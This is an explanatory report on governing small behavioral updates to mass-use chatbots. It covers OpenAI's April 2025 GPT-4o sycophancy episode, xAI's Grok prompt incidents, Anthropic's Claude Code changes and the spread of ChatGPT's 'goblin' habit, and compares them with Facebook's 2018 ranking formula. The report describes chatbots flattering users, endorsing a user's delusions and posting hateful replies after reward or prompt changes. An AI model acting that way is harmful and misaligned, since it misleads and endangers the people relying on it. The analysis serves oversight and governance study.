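# Governing small behavioral updates to AI models used by billions

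## What is a small behavioral update, and how does it reach users?

Companies that run AI chatbots keep changing them after release. Some changes add an ability, such as transcribing audio. Many others alter only the manner of the replies, such as how warm or brief they are, how readily they agree with the user, or how often they contain emoji. A *behavioral update* is a change of this second kind that a company makes to a model already in public use, without intending to add a capability. Everyone who opens a chatbot's app talks to one of a handful of models, so a single update can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. How these updates affect people, and what checks should come before them, are open questions in AI governance.

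A behavioral update can be as small as a change in how often ChatGPT uses people's names. In September 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT began nearly every reply with their name, and OpenAI told the model to do it less often. By late November, after the release of a new model, GPT-6.2, users were complaining of the reverse. One had gone through six conversations without seeing their name, although ChatGPT knew it, and another got generic pet names instead of a nickname that ChatGPT remembered. On 8 December, Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, reported that a fix was on its way to users and quoted Justin Bleuel of OpenAI as saying that the company had "overcorrected".

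### How many people one change reaches

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed that figure to ChatGPT specifically, according to Rocha's *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (2026). A month later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that its Gemini app had more than one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). These are the companies' own counts, and they aren't directly comparable because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month. Adding them would also overstate the total, since some people surely use both apps.

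Use is also concentrated. Rijo cites an estimate by the measurement firm Comscore that in June 2026 ChatGPT received 50% of the prompts that Americans sent to seven AI assistants, and Gemini 30%. Comscore gave neither panel sizes nor margins of error, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. But if they are roughly right, two companies decide how assistants respond to about four in five of those prompts.

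### Three ways to change a chatbot's manner

A company can train the model further, rewrite the instructions the model receives before each conversation, or change what users get by default.

A language model first learns from text in bulk, by predicting what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not yet behave like an assistant. The training after that, called *post-training*, shapes how the model answers people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of example answers written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the training system scores them, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats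 over a great many prompts.

The scores come from several *reward signals*. One may track whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, another whether users like it. The company gives each signal a weight. In the simplest form, the total reward for a response is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the score on one signal and each w is its weight. OpenAI has not published its formula, which may well be more complicated, but a weighted sum is enough to show where the trouble comes from.

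Suppose a model is trained on two signals, one for accuracy and one for the chance that a user will click thumbs-up, both running from 0 to 1. A user asks about a business plan with a hole in it. A frank reply scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.4 for thumbs-up, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. (All the numbers are invented.) With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on thumbs-up, the frank reply scores higher, 0.88 to 0.66. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it is still ahead, 0.76 to 0.72. With equal weights the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, and training starts to make flattery more likely. The two replies tie at an accuracy weight of about 0.56. An engineer who lowered the weight from 0.8 to 0.6 and saw the frank reply stay ahead would have little warning that lowering it by another 0.1 would reverse the ranking.

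Nobody in this example intended to increase flattery. The team may have had a good reason to give clicks more weight, since a thumbs-down usually marks an answer that went wrong. But weights are relative, so adding a signal has much the same effect as reducing the weight of all the others. OpenAI concluded that a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had a similar effect in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

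Training can also change several habits together. A click applies to a whole reply, not to one feature of it. Suppose that replies with the user's name in them also tend to be warmer and more agreeable, and that people like them. Giving clicks more weight would then strengthen all of these habits, and penalizing the use of names could also make replies somewhat less warm. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations unlike those it trained on. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists this as one reason ChatGPT's behavior departs from the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

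Post-training is the slowest of the three routes. OpenAI made five major such updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which often combined many minor adjustments that staff had tested separately. Releasing an update is much quicker than preparing it. The April 2025 update went out over two days, and its *rollback*, the return of users to the earlier version, took around 24 hours. A rollback removes everything that came with the update, including any improvements. To remove one trained habit and keep the rest, the company has to train the model again or mask the habit with an instruction. Unless the company announces a training change, outsiders can detect it only from the model's replies.

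The instruction would go in the *system prompt*, the standing text that the company gives the model before the user's first message. Editing it doesn't require training the model. When the April 2025 update went wrong, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to soften the worst of the behavior, then began rolling back the update the next day. Undoing an edit is as quick as making it, since the company only has to restore the old wording. But the company can't fully control how a model applies the wording. "Use names less often" doesn't specify how much less, and a new model may apply the same sentence more strictly than the old one did.

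That may explain the missing names. Bleuel wrote that OpenAI had asked "the previous model" to use names less, while the complaints that Keverenge describes followed the release of the new one. But this is a guess, and "asked" could mean either a line in the system prompt or post-training. When some users asked ChatGPT, it said it had instructions to avoid names unless the user explicitly requested them. Chatbots can make up such explanations, so the reply is only a clue. In ordinary use, people see the effects of a system prompt and have to infer what it says.

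The remaining route is the *default*, meaning what a user gets without choosing anything. A company can make a different model the standard one, or turn a feature on for everybody. In May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with more personalized answers and fewer gratuitous emoji. Paying users could stay with the older model for three months. Once a new model or feature exists, the company can move users onto it by changing a configuration, and can move them back the same way as long as it keeps the old version running. Changes to defaults are the easiest of these changes to see from outside, because a model has a name and a feature often has a switch in the settings menu. But a new name tells users only that something has changed, and they still have to find out for themselves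 whether the replies have become, for example, chattier or colder.

OpenAI also uses the word "default" for behavior within a conversation. Under its scheme, the model may adjust its default tone and style based on hints about what the user prefers, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed. Using someone's name seems to be a matter of tone. Users who wanted the model to use their names again could ask, but they first had to notice that it had stopped.

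Public notices don't supply the missing information. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for 21 September to 30 October include entries on flashcards, locked chats and a new way to pay for subscriptions in Vietnam, but none on names. The Model Spec can't supply that information either, because it describes the behavior OpenAI wants and leaves out the details of how OpenAI produces it. OpenAI can change a reward weight or reword a system prompt without changing the Spec.

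### Why social media feeds are the nearest precedent

Social media companies have used weighted formulas like this one for much longer. To fill a feed, a platform gathers the posts a user could see and predicts how likely that user is to click, comment, share or linger on each one. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. This ordering by formula is called *ranking*, and the clicks, comments, shares, time spent and return visits are called *engagement*. Changing one weight reorders every user's feed at once, as happened when Facebook raised the value of comments in 2018. The audiences are also similar in scale. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta's apps, which include Facebook and Instagram, averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026. Feeds therefore offer years of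 evidence about what happens when a company adjusts one formula for a very large number of people and judges the result largely by engagement. But a feed arranges what other people have written, while a chatbot writes the words itself and replies to the user, so the history of feeds is a better guide to how changing weights can go wrong than to how strongly a chatbot's manner affects the person reading.

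### How companies test and release a change

Before a wide release, a company will often run an *A/B test*, in which it gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. To test the use of names, for example, it would give one group a ChatGPT that uses them often and another group a ChatGPT that uses them rarely. Because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two replies people prefer side by side, and patterns of use. A test on 1% of its 1.2 billion weekly users involves 12 million people, which is enough to detect very small differences, though only in what the company records.

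A short test also misses effects that take time to appear. To detect them, the company can keep a *holdout group* of users on the old version for a long period, perhaps six months, after everyone else has moved. If hearing their own name every day led people to confide more in a chatbot, the change might not be visible in a week's data but might be in a comparison with the holdout group six months later.

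Researchers usually report such differences in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. Suppose people spend an average of 20 minutes a day with a chatbot, with an SD of 15 minutes. A change that adds 1.5 minutes then has an effect of 0.1 SD. On a measure that follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

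In a *staged rollout*, the company releases the change to a growing share of users and runs a check before each increase. The checks make this a safeguard, but a company can also release a change in steps without them. OpenAI began giving GPT-6 to paying ChatGPT users on 7 October 2026 and to free users the next day. One day is long enough to find out whether the servers can handle the load, and perhaps to catch the first complaints.

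### Three meanings of "small"

An update can be small in engineering effort, in visible difference or in its effect on people. These senses are easy to confuse, but an update that is small in one is often not small in another.

The effort an update takes is the easiest measure of its size to judge, but the least informative. A sentence in a system prompt takes minutes to write and applies to every conversation from then on. Yet how much the public learns about an update depends partly on the scale of its launch. OpenAI publishes system cards, which describe its safety testing, for what it calls "big new launches".

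Whether a change is visible depends on the observer. People notice when their own name is missing. But suppose a chatbot used to take the user's side in 50 of every 100 quarrels people described to it, and after an update takes it in 55. No user could see this change, because each one reads a single reply to a single quarrel and never learns what the earlier version would have written. Finding it requires thousands of replies from both versions.

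An update's effect on people is what it does to their beliefs, choices, habits or well-being, and a more visible change doesn't necessarily have a larger effect. Users notice fewer emoji at once, but that change may have no lasting effect on them. Some of the extra five quarrels in a hundred might end with the user sending an angry message they otherwise wouldn't have sent, even though the difference is invisible.

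OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update beforehand because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". Afterward the company wrote that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Taken literally, that is too strong, since a company that edits its chatbots constantly can't treat every edit as a major event. A more defensible claim is that low effort and similar-looking replies are poor evidence of a small effect, so somebody has to measure it. The public evidence about chatbots using people's names consists of complaints, which show that some people minded when chatbots used names too much, and later when they didn't use them. It is still unclear from these complaints whether a person who sees their own name in the replies trusts the chatbot more, or tells it more.

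## What happened when developers changed their chatbots' tone?

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented behavioral update so far, because OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong within days of withdrawing it. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have published comparable accounts of a few other cases. In each account a company is describing its own mistakes, so the admissions are fairly credible, but the explanations are less so.

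### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI wanted the update to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In Friday's entry in its *Model Release Notes*, the company mentioned "subtle changes" to how the model responds, meant to make it more proactive and better at guiding conversations.

Users soon complained of absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, describes a more worrying reply. A user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through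 the walls, and ChatGPT told the user it was proud of them. OpenAI conceded that the model had also fed people's doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began rolling back the update. Fortune reported that Altman posted on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and would follow for paying users, hopefully the same day. Some people therefore had the update for about five days, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

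### Why each check let it through

Each of the training changes that OpenAI combined in this update had looked beneficial by itself. The invented business plan example shows how testing changes separately can mislead. In that example, the frank reply scored higher as long as accuracy's weight was above about 0.56. Suppose the weight starts at 0.8 and three teams each propose a change that lowers it by 0.1. Any one change leaves it at 0.7 and any two at 0.6, so the frank reply still scores higher. All three together lower it to 0.5, and training begins to favor flattery, even though each team's own test was sound.

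OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. But it called this an early assessment and published no figures on how much each change contributed. The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

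The combined model then went through *offline evaluations*, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers to prepared prompts before any user sees it. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used for release decisions specifically tracked sycophancy, even though its Model Spec prohibited it. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and, to a lesser extent, answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. A model could therefore pass all of these tests and still flatter an ordinary person about a bad plan.

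The A/B test was even less likely to catch the problem, because it counted thumbs-up clicks and training had already rewarded the kind of replies that get them. A model that has learned to please people should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are any good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tested several candidate versions on users and released the one that stood out. If so, the test was partly another round of selection for being liked, which may have made the problem worse.

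Only the people who tried the model by hand noticed anything. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, though by the company's account the testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back a model with good scores. Nothing in the process required anyone to act on the testers' warning, and OpenAI launched the model. A week later, it called this "the wrong call".

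Monitoring after the release also worked, in that OpenAI recognized the problem by Sunday. But the company had rolled out the update to all users over two days, before it understood the complaints, and it mentions no check during the rollout.

### What employees told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Four employees said that people who tried the winning version, which staff called HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. OpenAI has confirmed less than that. It lists "usage patterns" among the results it considers in A/B tests, and its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That inference is reasonable for most products, but people may also return to a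 chatbot because it flatters them, and a count of return visits doesn't show which reason applies.

The testers' warning also sounds more specific in the reporting than in OpenAI's account. According to three employees, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, though it acknowledged that it had discussed the risk for some time. Both accounts could be accurate, since a Slack channel isn't a formal test report, but they suggest different remedies. Better tests might be enough if nobody had identified the problem, whereas if a team had identified it and managers released the model anyway, the team needed the power to stop the launch.

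The rollback may not have removed all of the sycophancy. OpenAI said the version it restored had "more balanced" behavior. But Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the restored version, from late March, among them. They report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by the blogger ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that GPT-4o had been learning from users' choices between pairs of responses, with millions of comparisons a day. If both reports are right, the April update was the most visible step in a longer drift. Comparing each version only with the previous one is a poor way to catch drift, because every step can look acceptable.

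The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. But the April update was live for less than a week, and the cases span months and several versions, so they are weak evidence about what this update did.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

In its second account, on 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to change its process in several ways:

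- Problems with behavior, including personality, would be *launch-blocking*, meaning that they would stop a release until resolved. This would apply even if the evidence was only a rough measure or testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process, and OpenAI would improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
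- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI would do more to measure whether its models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce updates whether or not they were "subtle", and explain their known limitations.

The first account also included a promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the use of feedback.

The promise about announcements is the easiest for outsiders to check, and OpenAI has largely kept it. In August 2024 the company introduced an update to GPT-4o with a joke about "bug fixes and performance improvements" and said it didn't yet know how to describe the changes in detail. Its later release notes are more informative. An entry in January 2026 announced a change to the system prompt that made the default personality more conversational, and one in March described an effort to cut teasers such as "You'll never believe…" from replies.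 OpenAI even announced a February update that Altman called "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. In August it published a full post, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), about an update meant to make answers more focused and reliable. OpenAI has still left some changes out, such as the instruction to use people's names less.

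OpenAI has mostly stopped listing known limitations. In June 2025 it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice could reduce audio quality and occasionally produce sounds resembling ads or background music. None of its entries on tone from October 2025 to May 2026 contains a comparable warning, and they describe only improvements. They also don't mention an alpha phase, though OpenAI had promised one only for "some cases".

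It is harder to tell whether bad behavior now blocks launches, since a launch that OpenAI stopped would probably leave no public trace. The public evidence is mixed. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The new version was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI responded quickly, but its tests before release had not prevented the problem. It has also begun to publish more about some updates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from 7 October, has sections on mental health conversations and on deceptive interactions with users. But a published test doesn't show that a bad result would have stopped the release.

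On 29 October 2026, three weeks after free users first got GPT-6, OpenAI updated their version to "reduce overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's notes. Flattering wording is milder than endorsing a delusion, and OpenAI may have noticed it before launch and judged it acceptable. Still, a year and a half after promising to test for sycophancy, the company released a model flattering enough to need correcting. On the same day, OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec. It may have had good reasons, but outsiders now have less to compare the model's tone against.

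Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also asked who had approved the launch and what score would have been bad enough to stop it. OpenAI's two accounts contain neither answer.

### Two prompt changes at xAI

OpenAI reviewed its update but reached the wrong conclusion. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, one change to the chatbot Grok skipped review, and another probably did too. Grok replies to people who tag it in posts on the social network X.

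At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* describes the episode and reproduces xAI's statement. The company called the change unauthorized and admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompts. It didn't name the person or say when it undid the change. It promised to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish Grok's system prompts.

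Less than eight weeks later, Grok was posting antisemitic comments. This time xAI blamed an accident. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other software that feeds into Grok added old instructions to the ones it was meant to receive. xAI tested which lines mattered by removing them, and Willison (2025), a programmer who follows AI products closely, quotes the three it identified. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the user's post, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI concluded that together these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its other values and to reinforce whatever opinions were already in a thread, including hate speech.

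xAI noticed the replies the next morning and switched the bot off on X that afternoon, 16 hours after the update, a timeline that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* also gives. The underlying model had not changed at all. In its full statement, copied on the Dutch page *Groks instructies*, xAI explained that it normally tests a new model first alone and then together with Grok's prompt and tools. An update to separate software probably didn't trigger those tests.

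The promise to publish the prompts didn't help either. Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the sentence about offending people and didn't find it. Publishing a prompt helps outsiders only if the chatbot actually receives that prompt. Another instruction could also explain the behavior. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had openly told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI doesn't list that line among the causes, but nobody outside the company can rule it out because only xAI could run the experiments.

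### A faster default and shorter answers at Anthropic

Anthropic's two changes were much more ordinary, and they affected the quality of the work more than the tone. Both were to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the tool's default effort, which determines how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. Anthropic explained the change inside the product, but users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company then made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

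The other change was meant to make a new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between steps to 25 words. It had tested the line for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After users complained about Claude Code in general, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the length limit had reduced programming performance by 3%, a drop the original tests were too narrow to detect. Anthropic deleted the line on 20 April.

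The complaints were hard to interpret because a third change, a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning, overlapped with the lower default. Each change affected different users at different times, so the result looked like a vague and inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company now says it will run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and gradually release any change that could make the model less capable.

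OpenAI made a similar mistake with a default. In January 2026 it shortened the thinking time on two of ChatGPT's settings because users preferred faster responses. It also unintentionally shortened the time on a third setting, which was for people who had asked for longer thinking, and restored it 25 days later.

### A trained habit that spread

OpenAI's November 2025 *GPT‑5.1* announcement described the new default model as "warmer". After the launch, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked OpenAI to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming, but a few months later, with GPT-5.4, the rate rose much further.

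The cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), was a reward signal for an optional personality called Nerdy. The signal was meant to encourage a playful style, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it also tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

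The habit spread beyond the users who had chosen Nerdy. During training, mentions rose by almost the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to answers written with it. OpenAI says this happened because it had reused some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, as examples for later training. It retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit too, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress it in Codex, its coding tool.

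Mentions of goblins are harmless and unusually easy to count. If the reward had slightly favored agreeing with the user instead, that habit could have spread in the same way, and searching for a single word would not have found it.

### The cases compared

Companies mostly write accounts of behavioral updates after users complain, so these cases leave out changes that nobody noticed, however large their effects. Users or staff spotted most of the problems by reading replies. The clear exception is o4-mini, where automated monitoring caught the problem. The times run from release to reversal, except for the goblins, whose starting date OpenAI doesn't know.

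| Case | Route of change | Intended effect | Actual effect | Who noticed | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Post-training, perhaps also system prompt | More intuitive and proactive replies | Flattery; support for users' anger, doubts and impulses | Some testers before launch, then users | About 5 days |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorized edit to system prompt | A specific answer on one political topic | Comments on South Africa in unrelated threads | Users | Not disclosed |
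| o4-mini, June 2025 | New model version | Better response length | More content flags | Automated monitoring | Less than a week |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions added by other software | None (accident) | Antisemitic and other hateful replies | xAI staff, the next morning | 16 hours, by switching the bot off |
| Goblins, from November 2025 | Reward signal | A playful optional personality | Creature metaphors throughout ChatGPT | Users and a safety researcher | About 4 months to retire Nerdy; habit persisted in GPT-5.5 |
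| Claude Code, March 2026 | Default | Faster answers | Answers that users found less intelligent | Users | 34 days |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | System prompt | Shorter answers | 3% drop on one evaluation | Anthropic's engineers, after general complaints | 4 days |

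## What happened when Facebook and Twitter changed a setting for everyone?

Most of the chatbot updates that went wrong lasted days or weeks, so we can learn little from them about what happens once people get used to a change. Facebook introduced a new ranking formula in January 2018 and kept it for years, though it repeatedly changed the numbers in it. Twitter, now X, changed its default way of sharing posts for eight weeks in late 2020. Twitter published figures on its change and its reasons for reversing it. Facebook published much less, but Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents to US regulators and Congress, and journalists obtained redacted copies.

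### Facebook's points for "meaningful" interactions

Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and they had been writing fewer original posts for years. A data scientist later wrote in a memo that the company "never really figured out why metrics declined", according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz. Staff thought video and other professional content were probably part of the problem.

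Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave the public a different reason for changing the feed. He cited research showing that passively consuming content was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result of the change. An internal training video mentioned both an "ethical duty" to users and the risk that they would leave. The two motives are compatible, but they call for different measurements. A company has to ask people whether they are better off, whereas it can measure how active they are by counting comments. Facebook built its new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), mainly from such counts.

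Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the leaked documents, gives the values for the first half of 2018. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", was worth 5, and so was a reshare without any added text. A reply to an event invitation was worth 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and text counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the people interacting merely belonged to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz report other values for event replies but agree on the rest.)

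To rank a feed, Facebook used these points as the weights on its predictions of what each user would do, then adjusted the total for how close the user was to the poster, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. The effect is easier to see with finished counts. Suppose one person posts a photo of a new puppy and another posts that the city should ban cars from the center. (Both posts and their counts are invented.)

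| Interaction | Points each | Puppy photo | Car ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 (100 points) | 20 (20 points) |
| Reaction emojis | 5 | 10 (50 points) | 10 (50 points) |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 (60 points) | 15 (450 points) |
| Total points | | 210 | 520 |

The post about the car ban gets fewer than half as many interactions but about two and a half times as many points. The formula doesn't account for the content of comments. "So cute!" is too short to count as significant, but an insult with a reason attached is usually long enough.

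The multipliers gave some protection against this. If the people arguing about the car ban are all strangers to one another, that post's score falls to 156 and the puppy ranks higher. If they belong to the same group, the score falls only to 260 and the car ban still ranks higher. Even among strangers, people who disagree can easily write the seven more comments needed to put the car ban ahead again.

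### How Facebook chose the numbers

Facebook settled on this goal in November 2017 and had a first version of the formula within just over a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, which helped Facebook set the multipliers. Many also placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet the formula gave a reshare with a few words added as much weight as a significant comment.

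Facebook based the point values partly on what people said was meaningful and partly on experiments. In the experiments, some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and Facebook used the results to predict how many additional posts people would write. This was a sensible way to choose points if the aim was to get people posting again, but it couldn't separate interactions that people valued from those that merely provoked them, because a heated argument can also bring people back to write more.

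A Facebook spokeswoman quoted by Metz said the company tested the formula three times on subsets of users before launch, at different strengths. She denied that MSI was a "sea change", saying Facebook had already counted likes, comments and shares. Hagey and Horwitz call it one of the biggest of Facebook's many changes to its algorithm. The change was easy to state and quick to build, but its effects were large, so it is better evidence about reweighting a whole formula than about a minor edit.

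### More comments, and angrier posts

By Facebook's own measures, the formula mostly worked. An internal note from November 2019 described it as "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including social interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the feed. But Hagey and Horwitz, citing tests from August 2018, report that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and daily user numbers mostly improved. The documents may refer to different tests or measures, but outsiders can't determine how the formula affected time spent without the data.

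Some results also differed from the average. In April 2018, Facebook found that MSI was reducing its daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September, it was using a different mixture, with more video, in 11 countries. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse, even as engagement improved.

In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the new formula rewarded divisive posts. A BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals struggled. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so it had an interest in complaining.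 But that November, a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and then found the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is a correlation, and upsetting stories may attract both clicks and angry comments. Either way, the pattern gave publishers a reason to post stories that made people angry.

Political parties in Europe also said they had adapted to Facebook's algorithm change, according to an April 2019 report by two Facebook researchers. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works". The Polish figure is the team's own estimate, and the documents don't name the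 party. Parties also have a motive to blame Facebook for their own negativity, but the Polish team's admission was unflattering, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

The outside evidence is thinner and more mixed. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, compared the pages of local US parties. In the first half of 2019, total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to those of Democratic posts, although the Democrats posted more often. The gap had opened by the fall of 2018 and didn't appear on Twitter, so a general shift in political mood is a less likely explanation. But several months had passed since the formula changed, and the midterm elections fell in between. Meta, Facebook's parent company, told NBC News that the finding was "implausible" because MSI had reduced public content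 in feeds, including posts from parties, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022). The finding and the reduction could both be real, since a formula can show fewer party posts overall and still favor the most combative ones.

It's unclear whether Facebook's decision to promote posts from friends cut publishers' traffic. Breitbart's traffic fell 46% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, and BuzzFeed's fell 13%, but these figures don't isolate the effect of the change. *Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) compared visits that 136 news sites received from Facebook with visits they received from Twitter, which hadn't changed its algorithm. It found no measurable effect through March 2018. The estimate was a drop of about 4%, with a margin of error from a 19% drop to a 14% rise,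 so the study can't rule out a moderate loss or one that came later. A less publicized change from December 2017, which demoted posts begging for likes and shares, seems to have cut visits from Facebook by about 14%.

### Why the fixes took so long

Facebook's data scientists proposed repairs to the formula from 2019 on. One repair targeted "downstream MSI", a factor that raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this factor for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. But when Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg resisted. Stepanov summarized his position in a memo as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."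 In effect, Facebook would block the repair if it reduced engagement, even though it had not withdrawn the formula after seeing signs of harm to political debate.

Facebook made one large cut in 2020, when it reduced the value of a reshare to 1.5 points but left the value of a comment high. The Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis suggests that this may have backfired, because comments then counted for relatively more and divisive posts reliably attract them. No public data show whether it did.

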